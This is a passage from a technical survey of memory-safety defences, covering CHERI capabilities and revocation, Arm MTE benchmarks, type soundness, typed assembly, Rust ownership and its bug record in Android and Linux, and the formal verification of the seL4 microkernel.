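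CHERI's standard answer is a system called Cornucopia, which *PICASSO* (2026) describes. When a program frees a block, the allocator puts it in quarantine. Once the quarantine reaches a set size, a revocation service sweeps the program's memory and clears the tags of any capabilities that point into the quarantine. The allocator can reuse the blocks only after this sweep. An improved version, Cornucopia Reloaded, sweeps on a second processor core while the program continues. If the program loads a capability from a page the service has not yet scanned, the processor interrupts the program so that the system can check the capability first. The system must still pause all the program's threads to inspect their registers.

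Quarantine leaves freed memory idle, and sweeping adds memory traffic. According to *CHERI-D* (2026), a sweep typically starts when the quarantine reaches 25% of the heap, the area from which programs allocate memory. Programs that allocate heavily trigger frequent sweeps, which compete with them for cache space and memory bandwidth. *PICASSO* calls sweeping the most contested aspect of CHERI, and both papers propose ways to rely on it less.

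The system also does not stop every use after free. An old pointer still works until a sweep finishes. The freed block contains no new object yet, which rules out the most useful attacks, but *CHERI-D* argues that attackers may exploit this window too. Revocation also covers only the heap. Li and colleagues note that pointers to stack objects and static data stay valid, and that the kernel of CheriBSD, the CHERI version of FreeBSD, has no revocation at all. They are unsure whether a practical scheme for kernels is possible, since Linux, for example, allocates memory for every network packet.

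### Proofs about the instruction set

Monotonicity fails if one instruction breaks it, and such an error is easy to miss in a long architecture manual. *2019 Rigorous*, a set of reading notes on the formal model of the MIPS version of CHERI, lists several errors from that work. A store instruction inherited from MIPS could write one byte past the permitted region. The instruction that returns from an exception could access a protected register without permission. Some misaligned loads could read memory without permission, and this error was in the hardware implementation as well as the model.

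*A Security Analysis of CheriBSD and Morello Linux* (2026) cites Morello-Cerise, a 2025 proof that Morello, the Arm version of CHERI, provides *strong encapsulation*. Roughly, this means that one piece of code can keep its private memory safe from untrusted code on the same machine. The draft RISC-V standard also requires designers of any future capability format to verify its guarantees formally before proposing it for ratification.

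These proofs cover the design, meaning the precise definition of what each instruction does. A manufacturer can still make a chip that departs from that definition. The proofs also leave out the allocators and switchers, and the bounds in the sixteen-byte example depend on such software. *Picking a CHERI Allocator* (2023) tested attacks on a range of memory allocators and found that some allocators undermined the protection programmers would expect from CHERI.

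### What share of known flaws CHERI would stop

Joly, ElSherei and Amar of Microsoft's security response team reviewed every memory-safety vulnerability reported to the company in 2019 (*Security Analysis of CHERI ISA*, 2020). They judged that CHERI, combined with other defences, would have reliably stopped at least two thirds of them. They made this assessment on paper, but they also wrote working attacks against CHERI software on an emulated machine. They praised CHERI's protection against out-of-bounds access but considered its protection against use after free and type confusion incomplete.

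The two-thirds figure is a share of memory errors, not of all vulnerabilities. Microsoft has attributed about 70% of its security problems to memory errors, so the figure amounts to a little under half of the total.

Li and colleagues classified 439 vulnerabilities of all kinds in the Linux and FreeBSD kernels by hand, with at least two people examining each one. They estimated that CHERI would block 61% with revocation and 35% without it. The lower figure applies today because CheriBSD's kernel has no revocation. For the 234 vulnerabilities taken from an earlier study of Linux device drivers, the figures were 70% for CHERI with revocation, 38% without it, and 84% for the programming language Rust. CHERI would not stop flaws such as the use of uninitialised memory, resource leaks and logic errors, but it would block out-of-bounds accesses, which often give attackers full control of a machine.

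### The price, and the cheaper alternative

Most commercial interest so far has gone to a simpler mechanism, Arm's Memory Tagging Extension (MTE), which already ships in ordinary processors and is spreading in phones. It works like PUMP's colours for memory and pointers, but with only 16 colours and one fixed rule. MTE colours memory in 16-byte units and keeps each pointer's colour in unused bits of its address. Pointers stay the same size, so engineers often need to change only the memory allocator.

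Meignan--Masson and colleagues compared the two mechanisms on six databases. They ran CHERI on a Morello board, a four-core research prototype, and MTE on a commercial 192-core server from Ampere. Each slowdown in the table is relative to unprotected software on the same machine.

| Database (lines of code) | CHERI: lines added / removed | CHERI: slowdown | MTE: lines added / removed | MTE: slowdown |
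|---|---|---|---|---|
| Redis (281,000) | 140 / 33 | 5% | 61 / 22 | 1% |
| LevelDB (93,000) | 12 / 9 | 53% | 13 / 12 | 7% |
| SQLite (404,000) | 35 / 3 | Within measurement error | 15 / 3 | Within measurement error |
| LadyBugDB (370,000) | 55 / 10 | Negligible | 63 / 2 | 9–14% |
| DuckDB (986,000) | Simple queries only | – | 225 / 10 | Up to 5% on average |
| MySQL (4,070,000) | Not ported | – | 56 / 5 | Up to 6% |

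Few lines needed to change, but finding them took work. Programmers often store a pointer in a plain 64-bit integer, which discards the other half of the capability, so they have to switch to an integer type that preserves it. Redis used a pointer to its first command-line argument to write over all the others, which CHERI forbids because each argument has its own bounds. MySQL depends on the encryption library OpenSSL, and the researchers found no pure-capability version of it. In SQLite, they avoided a larger rewrite by leaving the allocator's capabilities too broad, so buggy code could still corrupt the allocator's records. Converting the FreeBSD kernel was a much larger job and took seven months, according to Li and colleagues, though individual drivers often needed only a couple of changed lines.

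The slowdown depends mainly on how many pointers a program follows and stores. Capabilities are twice as long as ordinary pointers, so half as many fit in the processor's cache. LevelDB holds recent data in a structure full of pointers, while SQLite and LadyBugDB refer to most of their data by number. Memory use followed the same pattern, rising by up to 66% for Redis and LevelDB and almost not at all for SQLite and LadyBugDB. In tests of single data structures, reads and writes in a B+ tree, a common database index, took 13 to 33% longer. Operations on a queue shared between threads took almost ten times as long in the worst case.

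Meignan--Masson and colleagues summarise CHERI's overhead as 20 to 60%, but only one of their four working ports, LevelDB, falls in that range. The figures come from a prototype processor and ports by people who do not maintain these databases. The figures probably exclude the overhead of revocation, since the team used a C library for Linux, and Linux on Morello does not support revocation. Three years earlier, *Picking a CHERI Allocator* concluded that comparing the speed of programs with and without capabilities was not yet meaningful.

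MTE has lower overhead than CHERI partly because its guarantees are weaker. In 200 runs of each test, MTE caught 89% of out-of-bounds accesses and 88% of uses after free. It missed the rest because two blocks happened to have the same colour. CHERI caught every out-of-bounds access. MTE left the stack and global variables unprotected because only Android's development tools currently cover them. It also misses overflows that stay within one 16-byte unit.

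A defence with an 11% miss rate is useful for finding bugs, but it protects poorly if a service restarts after every crash and the attacker can try again. If each attempt has an independent 11% chance of success, the attacker needs about nine attempts on average. Carlini and colleagues expected defences that merely make attacks tedious to lose much of their value against AI models, and MTE seems to fit that description better than CHERI does.

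### Chips and announcements in 2026

Filardo, Laurie and colleagues (2024), who include several of CHERI's designers, suggested that CHERI may be the fastest path to widely deployed memory safety. The hardware available at the time was for research. According to Microsoft's *An Armful of CHERIs* (2022), Arm's Morello boards went to industry partners in a limited run from January 2022. They were never a commercial product. Microsoft developed CHERIoT, a version of CHERI for microcontrollers, the small chips in devices such as sensors and door locks. According to *CHERI under Fault Injection* (2026), CHERIoT has built-in support for compartments and for protection against use after free.

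SCI Semiconductor, a British company, is the furthest along with a commercial chip. CHERIoT (2025) reported in November 2025 that the first of SCI's ICENI microcontrollers were on their way back from the factory, with mass production to follow in 2026. In September 2026, Tech.eu's *SCI Semiconductor raises £5M to ramp up production of memory-safe chips* (2026) reported that the company had made its first devices, taken orders worth over £2 million and raised £5 million to speed up production. These are the company's own figures, and they don't show that it is shipping in volume. In November 2026, a trade article, Hackett's *SCI Semiconductor* (2026), still described the ICENI range as under development.

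OpenTitan, an open-source project, designs security chips that act as a *root of trust*, the component on which a computer's other security checks depend. Its first chip, Earl Grey, is in mass production and ships in Chromebooks, but it does not use CHERI. Its planned successor, Earl Grey 2, will offer CHERIoT as an option, so customers with certified software can leave it off. OpenTitan (2026) expects the design work to run through the first half of 2027.

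Codasip, which licenses processor designs to chip makers, announced in April 2026 that it would sell its low-end RISC-V business and concentrate on CHERI. *Codasip Shifts Focus to Cyber-Resilient SoCs, Divests Low-End RISC-V Business* (Cox, 2026) reports that the company plans to offer complete CHERI chips as well as designs. The announcement shows that Codasip is willing to stake its business on CHERI, but it is not evidence of demand.

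The CHERI standard for RISC-V is late. RISC-V International's *CHERI Ratification Plan* scheduled final approval for 29 September 2025. Eight months after that date, LLVM (2026), the project behind one of the main C compilers, added its first support for the new base instructions, based on draft 0.9.8.2. According to the draft, anything in it could still change, although few changes are expected. Until ratification, companies that build RISC-V chips with CHERI risk having to revise their hardware or maintain their own variant of the software tools.

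## Programming languages that rule out classes of attack

CHERI stops a faulty memory access when a program attempts it. A programming language can prevent such an access earlier, because its compiler can reject a program that might make one. The compiler does this with a *type checker*, which gives every expression a type, such as "integer" or "pointer to an integer", and rejects programs that use a value of one type where the language requires another. This works on ordinary processors, but it protects only code written in that language.

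### Progress and preservation

A tiny language is enough to show what a type checker can guarantee. It has integers, addition and two operations on memory: new(*e*) puts the value of *e* in a fresh memory cell and returns a pointer to it, and read(*e*) returns the contents of the cell that *e* points to. The typing rules are:

- Every integer has type Int.
- If *e*₁ and *e*₂ have type Int, then *e*₁ + *e*₂ has type Int.
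- If *e* has type *T*, then new(*e*) has type Ptr *T*.
- If *e* has type Ptr *T*, then read(*e*) has type *T*.

The program read(new(5)) + 2 has type Int. When it runs, new(5) creates a cell containing 5 and returns its address, ℓ. The program becomes read(ℓ) + 2, then 5 + 2, and finally 7. The program read(1016) has no type, because 1016 is an integer and read needs a pointer, so the type checker rejects it. C accepts the equivalent program if the programmer adds a cast, an instruction to treat a value of one type as another.

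A program is *stuck* if it has not finished and no rule of the language covers its next step, as with read(1016). On a real machine it would do whatever the hardware happens to do, and attackers exploit exactly that. *Type soundness* is the theorem that a program with a type never gets stuck. Researchers usually prove it in the form that Andrew Wright and Matthias Felleisen introduced in 1994:

- *Progress*: if *e* has a type, then *e* is either a finished value or can take another step.
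- *Preservation*: if *e* has type *T* and takes a step to *e*′, then *e*′ also has type *T*.

Progress means that a well-typed program is not stuck, and preservation means that it remains well typed after each step, so a well-typed program never gets stuck, however long it runs. For read(ℓ), progress holds because every pointer came from new, so its cell exists. Preservation holds because a cell created for an integer always contains an integer.

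The theorem rules out using an integer as a pointer, adding two pointers, and reading memory that the program never received. A program can still run forever, use up all the memory, compute the wrong sum or send a password to a stranger. Programs usually have to check array bounds at run time, because the type checker can seldom determine the index in advance. Language designers therefore count stopping with an error as a legitimate outcome, so trying to write 20 bytes to a 16-byte buffer can still crash a type-safe program.

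Progress fails if the language gains an operation free(*e*). After free(ℓ), the pointer ℓ still has type Ptr Int, but its cell is gone. Java avoids the problem by omitting free and using a garbage collector. In Cyclone, a safe dialect of C, the type checker tracked which memory was still allocated at each point in the program. Morrisett (2007), in *PECASE*, reported that small Cyclone benchmarks ran about 60% slower than C on average, while a web server came within 2% of C's throughput. When the Cyclone compiler, which is written in Cyclone, compiled itself, it could prove over 92% of the bounds and null-pointer checks unnecessary and remove them.

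### Machine code with types and proofs

Processors run machine code, so a faulty compiler can turn a well-typed program into an unsafe one. Type-safe languages also depend on a lot of unsafe code. Morrisett wrote in *The Engineering Challenges of Trustworthy Computing* that a modern Java run-time system contained well over half a million lines of C code.

Morrisett, David Walker, Karl Crary and Neal Glew proposed *typed assembly language* in 1998. Their compiler keeps the types all the way down to assembly code, the readable form of machine code. Each block of code states what the processor's registers must contain when the block starts:

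```
add_cell: {r1: Int, r2: Ptr Int}
    load r3, [r2]
    add  r1, r1, r3
    jump done
```

The checker confirms that r2 is a pointer, records that r3 now contains an integer, and allows the addition. It also allows the jump if the "done" block requires an integer in r1. A load from r1 would fail the check. Morrisett and his co-authors proved type soundness for the assembly language itself, so anyone who checks the types no longer has to trust the compiler.

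Types can express only some safety rules. George Necula's *proof-carrying code* allows any rule that the two parties can state in a suitable logic:

1. The recipient publishes a safety policy, e.g. that the program may write only to addresses 1000 to 1015.
2. The producer sends the machine code together with a proof that it obeys the policy.
3. The recipient's software reads the code and computes a logical formula which, if true, guarantees that the code obeys the policy.
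4. A small checker confirms that the proof establishes this formula.

Finding the proof may be difficult, but checking it is mechanical. If an attacker changes the code in transit, the recipient computes a new formula, and the old proof either fails or still shows that the changed code is safe. Morrisett thought the approach could give fine-grained protection with little overhead, but he warned of serious verification challenges.

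RockSalt, by Morrisett and four colleagues (2012), checks machine code that comes with no proof. Google's Native Client allowed the Chrome browser to run machine code from websites after a checker confirmed that it would stay inside a sandbox. This check is hard on x86 processors because their instructions vary in length, so a jump into the middle of one can execute a different instruction that the checker never examined. Native Client therefore required computed jumps to land on multiples of 32 bytes and forbade instructions from crossing those boundaries.

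Morrisett told Muehlhauser that Google's original checker was too hard to prove correct with the tools his team had. The team designed a simpler one, which describes the permitted instruction sequences as patterns and turns them into lookup tables. They proved in Rocq that accepted code stays in the sandbox, assuming their model of the x86 is accurate. The new checker was also faster than Google's.

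A checker that has not been proved correct can be a weak point. The Linux kernel uses such a checker, the eBPF verifier, to decide whether small programs from users may run inside the kernel. According to Help Net Security's *Anthropic's AI bug tests uncover previously undisclosed flaws* (2026), Anthropic's models found more than 100 bugs in the verifier by trying to prove informally that it was correct.

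### Ownership and borrowing in Rust

Rust is the first widely used language to offer memory safety without a garbage collector. Each value has one *owner*, usually a variable, and Rust frees the value when its owner goes out of scope. Other code can *borrow* the value through a reference. Each reference has a *lifetime*, the part of the program during which it must stay valid. Take these four lines:

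```rust
let name = String::from("Ada");
let r = &name;
drop(name);
println!("{r}");
```

Line 1 allocates memory for the text and makes `name` its owner. Line 2 borrows the text through `r`. Line 3 passes ownership to `drop`, which frees the memory. Line 4 would then print whatever is in that memory. The lifetime of `r` runs from line 2 to its last use in line 4. Because line 3 passes ownership of the text during that lifetime, the compiler rejects the program. Swapping the last two lines makes it compile. Rust catches the error without a run-time check or the kind of memory sweep CHERI uses.

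The compiler also forbids changing a value through one reference while another reference to it is in use. For example, adding an item to a list may move the list to a larger block of memory and free the old one, which would leave any reference to an existing item pointing at freed memory. The same rule prevents *data races*, in which two threads access the same memory without coordination and at least one writes to it.

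Some correct code cannot satisfy these rules. A driver has to write to fixed hardware addresses, and a doubly linked list needs two pointers to each item. Rust lets programmers write such code in blocks marked `unsafe`, where they can follow unchecked pointers and call functions written in C. The compiler still applies its other checks inside the block, but the programmer is responsible for the operations it cannot check. Much of Rust's standard library contains unsafe code behind a safe interface, meaning that callers who avoid `unsafe` should not be able to cause a memory error.

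Progress and preservation cannot justify these interfaces, because the typing rules do not cover the code behind them. In *RustBelt* (2018), Ralf Jung, Jacques-Henri Jourdan, Robbert Krebbers and Derek Dreyer instead gave each type a meaning in logic. Owning a pointer to an integer, for example, means having exclusive permission to use a memory cell that contains an integer. They proved in Rocq that every typing rule in their model of Rust is valid under these meanings. For libraries with unsafe code, such as locks and shared pointers, they proved that each function satisfies the meaning of its type. A program whose only unsafe code is in the verified libraries is therefore free of memory errors and data races. The work also exposed a mistake in Rust's standard library that let threads share access to locked data when this was unsafe.

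RustBelt covers a simplified Rust and selected libraries. It leaves out, for instance, the clean-up after a *panic*, Rust's response to a serious error, in which the program abandons its current functions one after another. *Memory Safety Bugs in Rust Standard Library* (Bae, 2026) describes several flaws that Microsoft's FORGE Lab found with an AI scanner. Entirely safe code can trigger some of them. One recurring cause was unsafe code that relied on other code not to panic. In the other cases, the unsafe code relied on user-supplied code or the underlying system to behave correctly.

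### Operating systems without memory maps

Type-safe programs cannot forge pointers, so a kernel that runs only such programs can do without memory maps, as SAFE did. Microsoft Research built Singularity in the 2000s to try this on ordinary processors. Its kernel and programs could all run in one address space and in the processor's privileged mode. Programs shared no objects and communicated by messages. The compiler prevented a program from using a message after sending it, much as Rust prevents code from using a value after its ownership moves. Switching between programs was fast because the processor did not have to change memory maps.

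But an error in Singularity's compiler, garbage collector or remaining unsafe code could expose every program at once. Jean Yang and Chris Hawblitzel reduced this risk in Verve (2010). They put the garbage collector, interrupt handling and device access into a small core verified with an automated prover. They wrote the rest of the kernel and the applications in C# and compiled them to typed assembly language. A checker verifies the compiled code, so nobody has to trust the C# compiler. The trusted computing base still includes the boot loader, the checking tools, the core's specification and the hardware. Verve guarantees only safety, so its scheduler could still leave a program waiting forever.

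The Spectre attacks, disclosed in 2018, weakened the case for relying on types alone to isolate programs. A processor may run ahead of a bounds check and read data the program isn't allowed to access. It discards the result, but the read changes the cache, which affects how long later memory accesses take. A type-safe program can measure these differences to learn secrets from elsewhere in the same address space.

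### Type systems that track secrets

Jif, which Andrew Myers developed as an extension of Java, adds secrecy labels to types. Suppose `salary` and `grade` are secret, while `bonus` and `shown` are public. A type checker like Jif's accepts this program, written here in simplified form:

```
grade = 0;
if (bonus > 1000) grade = 1;
```

and rejects this one:

```
shown = 0;
if (salary > 50000) shown = 1;
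```

The rejected program contains an implicit flow, because `shown` reveals whether the salary exceeds 50,000. Like SAFE, the checker keeps a label for the program counter. It allows an assignment *x* = *e* only if

*L*(*e*) ∨ *L*(pc) ≤ *L*(*x*),

where ≤ means "is at most as restrictive as". Inside the `if`, *L*(pc) is at least the label of the condition. In the rejected program the condition is secret and `shown` is public, so the inequality fails.

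SAFE and its language Breeze apply rules like this while the program runs. Jif applies most of them at compile time, when it can examine both branches, so it needs few run-time checks. Dennis Volpano, Geoffrey Smith and Cynthia Irvine proved in 1996 that a small type system of this kind guarantees non-interference. Jif's labels also name the data's owners, who can declassify it, and its permitted readers. Fabric, a successor to Jif, extends this approach to programs that run across computers whose owners do not trust one another.

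Such checkers also reject some harmless programs. If the rejected program had a last line that reset `shown` to 0, its final public value would be the same whatever the salary was, but the checker would still reject the assignment inside the `if`. Programmers must also label their data, which few have been willing to do. Rust requires less work from programmers and is much more widely used.

### Memory errors in Android

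Google's Android has the most extensive published record of a large project's results after adopting Rust. Google counted 223 memory-safety vulnerabilities in Android in 2019 and 85 in 2022, according to ThreatDown, and The Hacker News (2025) reports that the number later fell below 50. Their share of all Android vulnerabilities fell from 76% to 24% over six years. *Rust in Android* (Vander Stoep, 2025) reports that the share fell below 20% for the first time in 2025.

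Vander Stoep, a Google engineer, also compared vulnerability rates in Rust with those in C and C++. Android contained about 5 million lines of Rust, in which Google had found one potential memory-safety vulnerability, a buffer overflow that it fixed before release. That is 0.2 per million lines, compared with a historical rate of about 1,000 for C and C++. A single case is limited evidence, but even five cases would mean only one per million lines. About 4% of the Rust code, or 200,000 lines, was in unsafe blocks. If those lines were as error-prone as C, they alone would have contained about 200 vulnerabilities.

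The fall in Android's total is weaker evidence for Rust than these densities, because it has other possible causes. Flaws tend to be most common in new code, since people find and fix them as code ages. Google was writing less new C++ each year while its old C++ matured, which would have reduced memory errors even if Google had written its new code in Java instead of Rust. Android also gained defences such as a hardened memory allocator, which made the one Rust overflow impossible to exploit.

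Android's Rust code is young, so it should have more flaws per line than old C++, but people have also had less time to find them. Vander Stoep compared its density of memory errors with that of C and C++ over their whole history, although C++ from the same years would have been a fairer match. He made a closer comparison of general quality, using changes of similar size by overlapping groups of Google developers. Android's engineers rolled back medium and large Rust changes about a quarter as often as C++ ones. Teams may have chosen Rust for easier tasks, but neither that nor the code's age seems likely to account for a thousandfold gap in memory errors, so the language probably explains most of it.

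Old C++ code remains a risk. Cybernews' *Millions of Android phones face massive hacking risk* (2026) describes a critical overflow bug in a C++ file with a 2017 copyright notice. The bug, fixed in November 2026, could let an attacker run code on a phone without any action by its owner. About 44% of active Android devices run versions too old to receive the fix.

### Rust in the Linux kernel

In December 2025 the Linux kernel's maintainers assigned the first CVE number to a flaw in the kernel's Rust code. OSV's *CVE-2025-68260* (2025) traces it to a single unsafe operation in Binder, which Android programs use to exchange messages. The operation removes an item from a linked list. According to a comment beside it, the item would always be either in that list or in none. But another function moved all the items to a temporary list, released the lock and then worked through them. Meanwhile,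 a second thread could remove an item, and the two threads would corrupt the links between items.

Greg Kroah-Hartman, who maintains the stable kernel releases, wrote that the flaw could only cause a crash (gregkh, 2025). OSV rates its severity as high, with a score that assumes an attacker could also read and change data. Kroah-Hartman noted that 159 other kernel CVEs issued that day were for C code. That count is weak evidence about the languages' relative safety, because nearly all of the kernel's roughly 40 million lines are C.

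Vulnerability counts also depend on how hard people look. *Linuxカーネルで修正される脆弱性が急増、1リリース2000件に迫る* (Mynavi News, 2026) reports that the number of CVEs fixed per Linux kernel release rose from about 500 to nearly 2,000 during 2026, probably in part because of AI code analysis. *How memory safety CVEs differ between Rust and C/C++* (Kobzol, 2026) warns that different reporting conventions also distort comparisons between languages. Rust developers treat a library as faulty if any program written in safe Rust could use it to cause a memory error, even if no existing program does, while C developers usually blame the program that misuses the library.

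In a conference talk reported in OpenNET's *Грег Кроа-Хартман рассказал о том, как Rust может помочь* (2026), Kroah-Hartman estimated that Rust would have prevented about 60% of the kernel's bugs. Many of these are small slips, such as forgetting to release a lock after an error. In the kernel's Rust code, a programmer can reach data protected by a lock only after taking the lock, and Rust releases the lock automatically. He expects Rust to spread through new drivers and subsystems and sees no plan to rewrite the kernel.

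### Logic errors and faulty compilers

A type checker for memory safety cannot detect that a programmer forgot to restrict an administrator's page to administrators. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) concerns errors of this kind, in which software breaks the implicit rules of its own design. One was in Caliptra, an open-source root of trust whose firmware is written in Rust. Help Net Security reports that a flaw in Caliptra's update process could let the chip run firmware it had not verified. Another, in macOS, let an ordinary user take ownership of files outside Apple's System Integrity Protection and gain root (administrator) access. Both flaws now have patches. Types can enforce some permission rules, as Jif's do for secrecy, but only if programmers state those rules.

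The type checker can also be wrong. Anthropic's models found several dozen type-safety problems in the Rust compiler, including one that let safe code access freed memory. *What the 11-year-old Rust borrow checker bug means* (Owen, 2026) describes a similar bug, reported in October 2026, that lets a program store a short-lived reference where the type requires a long-lived one. The Rust project considers the bug exploitable only by deliberately malicious code, so it poses little risk to programmers who use Rust to catch their own mistakes. But a system that relied on Rust's type checker to confine untrusted programs, as Singularity relied on its own, would be vulnerable, because an attacker could write a program that the checker wrongly accepts.

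## seL4: how an operating-system kernel is proved correct

To rule out logic errors as well as memory errors, engineers have to prove *functional correctness*, which means that for every input, a program does only what its specification allows. In 2009, researchers at NICTA, an Australian research centre, and the University of New South Wales completed such a proof for a microkernel called seL4. They wrote it in the proof assistant Isabelle, where the word "sorry" marks a step that is assumed but not proved. They removed the last "sorry" on 29 July, according to the seL4 Foundation's *seL4 News*. In *seL4*, Klein, Elphinstone and colleagues (2009) described this as, to their knowledge, the first such proof for a complete general-purpose kernel.

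### What the kernel does

Mainstream operating systems have tens of millions of lines of code, while seL4 has 10,000 to 12,000 (Heiser, *seL4*, 2026). Its designers, including Gernot Heiser, kept out of the kernel everything that can run outside it. seL4 provides threads, address spaces, messages and capabilities, and schedules processor time. It has no file system or network code, and its only device driver is for the timer. All other drivers and services run as ordinary programs.

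An seL4 capability is a record in the kernel's memory. A program refers to it by its position in a table, and the kernel checks that the entry permits the requested operation. This design needs no special processor, but unlike CHERI, it cannot stop a program from overflowing one of its own buffers.

Suppose a photo application wants to run a decoder that it does not trust:

1. When the machine starts, the kernel gives the first program capabilities for all free memory, which seL4 calls *untyped*. That program passes some of them to the photo application.
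2. The application asks the kernel to *retype* parts of this memory. One part becomes the record of a new thread, others become the decoder's memory map and pages, and another becomes an endpoint, through which threads exchange messages.
3. The application puts a capability for sending to the endpoint into the decoder's table and starts the thread. The decoder can now use its own pages and send messages to the application, and nothing else.
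4. When the pictures are done, the application revokes the capabilities and gets its memory back.

The kernel never allocates memory for itself after start-up, so an attacker who creates thousands of threads uses up only the memory their own program holds.

Capabilities also prevent *confused deputy* attacks. For example, a user might ask a printing service to save a document under the name of the service's own accounts file, which the service is allowed to write to. If the system checks only who is writing, the service overwrites its accounts. On seL4, the user would have to give the service a capability for the file, and the user has none for the accounts. Heiser says that all other verified kernels are open to this attack.

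Programs on a microkernel reach every service by sending messages, so slow messages would slow the whole system. Klein and colleagues measured 224 processor cycles for a one-way message in seL4, compared with 206 in a related kernel that used hand-written assembly code. In 2009 the proof did not yet cover the fast C code that produced the 224-cycle result, but it now does on Arm processors.

### Preconditions, postconditions and invariants

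A proof about a kernel consists mostly of small proofs about single functions. Here is a simplified memory allocator, which is not seL4's own code:

```c
word take(word n) {
    word start = next;
    next = next + n;
    return start;
}
```

A free region of memory ends just before the address `end`, and `next` is the first unused address in it. The function hands out the next *n* bytes. Its *precondition* states what must be true when it starts:

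next ≤ end  and  *n* ≤ end − next.

Its *postcondition* states what will then be true when it returns. If *a* is the value of `next` at the start,

result = *a*,  next = *a* + *n*  and  next ≤ end.

The function's code returns *a* and sets `next` to *a* + *n*. The last part follows from the precondition, because *n* ≤ end − *a* implies *a* + *n* ≤ end. Since the sum is no larger than `end`, it also fits in a machine word.

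The precondition `next` + *n* ≤ `end` is not sufficient, because numbers on a 32-bit machine wrap around at 4,294,967,296. If `next` is 4,294,967,000 and *n* is 1,000, the machine computes a sum of 704, and the test succeeds. A proof assistant with an accurate model of machine arithmetic will reject any proof that relies on this precondition alone. The seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Version 16.0.0 Release* (2026) warns people who write memory allocators on top of the kernel about nearly the same mistake.

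The function checks nothing, so its caller must first ensure that the precondition holds. If *n* comes from a user program, the kernel has to compare it with end − next. Klein and colleagues found that missing checks on user input were among the main design errors that their proof exposed.

The condition next ≤ end holds before and after the call. Conditions that every kernel operation has to preserve are called *invariants*. There are more than 150 invariants, and about 80% of the properties that the team proved concern them. One requires that every item in a doubly linked list points back to the item before it. Such invariants take a lot of work to prove because the proof has to show that no code anywhere in the kernel breaks them. The Binder flaw in Linux violated a rule of this kind that was written only in a comment.

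Reusing memory takes some of the hardest proofs, because they must rule out any use after free. seL4 keeps a tree that shows which capability came from which, and before it reuses a block it checks only that the block's untyped capability has no children. The invariants show that this quick check is enough:

- Every object in use has a capability somewhere.
- Every capability for an object inside the block descends from the block's own capability. If that one has no children, the block contains no object in use.
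- If one object refers to another, the second leads back to the first. An object that is not in use refers to nothing, so nothing can refer to it.

### Refinement

The team described the kernel at three levels. The *abstract specification* defines what each operation does. Its scheduler may run any ready thread or an idle thread. The *executable specification* adds how each operation works, so its scheduler searches through queues from the highest priority to the lowest. The team wrote this specification in Haskell, and a tool translated it into Isabelle. The bottom level is the C code, which programmers wrote by hand for speed. They had to avoid some features of C, such as `goto` and pointers to local variables, to keep the proof manageable.

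*Refinement* connects the levels. Let σ be a state of the specification and *s* a state of the C program, and let *R*(σ, *s*) mean that the two correspond. The C program refines the specification if their starting states correspond and the following condition holds:

whenever *R*(σ, *s*) and *s* → *s*′, there is a σ′ with σ → σ′ and *R*(σ′, *s*′).

If the states of the C code and the specification correspond before a step, the code's step matches one that the specification allows, and the states still correspond afterwards. The same argument then applies to the next step, and so to a run of any length.

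Take a specification that says "choose any thread *t* from the set *ready*, and make *t* the current thread". The C code has two lines:

```c
t = queue[0];
current = t;
```

Let *R* mean that the queue contains exactly the threads in *ready* and that both levels have the same current thread. Suppose *ready* is {A, B} and the queue is [B, A]. The C code always makes B current in this state. The specification allows A or B, and the C code only has to match one of these choices, so choosing B in the specification too gives a matching step, and *R* still holds. This works for any non-empty queue, because *R* guarantees that its first thread is in *ready*.

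If the queue is empty, `queue[0]` is not a thread, so the specification has no matching step and the proof fails. The programmer has to add code for this case, and in seL4 that code runs the idle thread.

Klein and colleagues proved that the executable specification refines the abstract one and that the C code refines the executable one, so the C code refines the abstract specification. In their model, a user program may change the memory it can reach in any way, so the theorem still holds when the program is malicious.

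### What each theorem adds

An attacker who has taken over a web server on an seL4 machine may want the secret key of a signing service on the same machine.

Functional correctness stops the attacker from exploiting a programming error in the kernel. The C code has no buffer overflows or null-pointer accesses, it cannot loop forever, and it rejects malformed requests exactly as specified. But if the specification let the web server write to the signing service's memory, a correct kernel would allow it too. Klein and colleagues concede that a cynic could say their kernel has precisely the same bugs as its specification. They reply that the abstract specification is a third as long as the C code when both are written in the same notation, and that it uses simpler concepts, so people can reason about it more easily.

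*Integrity* means that no program can change data without a capability that authorises the change. Without it, the attacker might replace the signing key. The team proved integrity for the specification, and refinement extends the result to the C code. The seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Proofs* pairs integrity with availability, which means that one program can't interfere with another's access to its resources. An attacker may still be able to read the key even if both properties hold.

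*Confidentiality* prevents this. It is a form of non-interference, and it is harder to guarantee than integrity because the specification leaves choices open. A scheduler that chose the next thread according to one bit of the key would still refine "run any thread that is ready", but the attacker could learn the bit from when the web server ran. The theorem therefore holds only between *domains*, which are groups of threads that take turns on a fixed timetable. It does not cover timing channels.

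The theorems so far concern C code, but the processor runs the machine code that the compiler produces from it. The compiler, GCC, has hundreds of thousands of lines of code and probably contains errors. An attacker could exploit a flaw that GCC introduced into a correct kernel. For some processors, an automatic tool proves that the machine code behaves as the C code should, which removes the compiler from the trusted computing base.

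All of this depends on which programs hold which capabilities at the start. If the start-up program gives the web server a capability for the signing service's memory, the attacker can read the key even though every theorem still holds. Developers can write down the intended distribution of capabilities in a small language called capDL. On one 32-bit Arm configuration, a verified program then sets up the system to match.

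### What the proofs assume

The seL4 Foundation's *What the Proofs Assume* lists what engineers still have to check by other means:

- The processor works as its formal model predicts, and nobody has tampered with it.
- The assembly code is correct. On Arm this is about 340 lines, mainly for entering and leaving the kernel.
- The kernel manages the processor's caches correctly, including the one that holds recent entries of the memory maps.
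- About 1,200 lines of boot code load the kernel and leave it in a correct initial state.
- No device writes to memory where it should not. Network cards and disk controllers often have *direct memory access*, which bypasses the memory maps, so a malicious driver could tell a card to overwrite the kernel.

Many computers have a unit called an IOMMU that limits which memory a device can access directly. But according to the seL4 Foundation's *Verified Configurations*, none of the verified versions of the kernel accounts for it. For the guarantees to hold, developers must verify the drivers of devices that can access memory directly.

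In July 2026 the seL4 Foundation fixed a flaw that the kernel's proof had missed because of one of its assumptions. On 32-bit Arm, a program with suitable capabilities could crash the kernel by requesting cache maintenance on a page that was no longer mapped. Every earlier version had the flaw, including the verified ones. The proof uses a model in which cache operations have no effect on the kernel, so the missing check made no difference to the proof. The same release fixed a thread-switching error, also present in verified configurations, that could let one thread overwrite another's value in a processor register.

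The seL4 Foundation says that nobody has found a functional-correctness defect in the verified code since 2009. It also acknowledges small defects in every class of unverified code, including defects like the cache flaw. Errors in unverified code can still crash a user's machine. The tally is the project's own, but anyone can inspect the code and the proofs, which have been public since 2014.

### Which versions have which proofs

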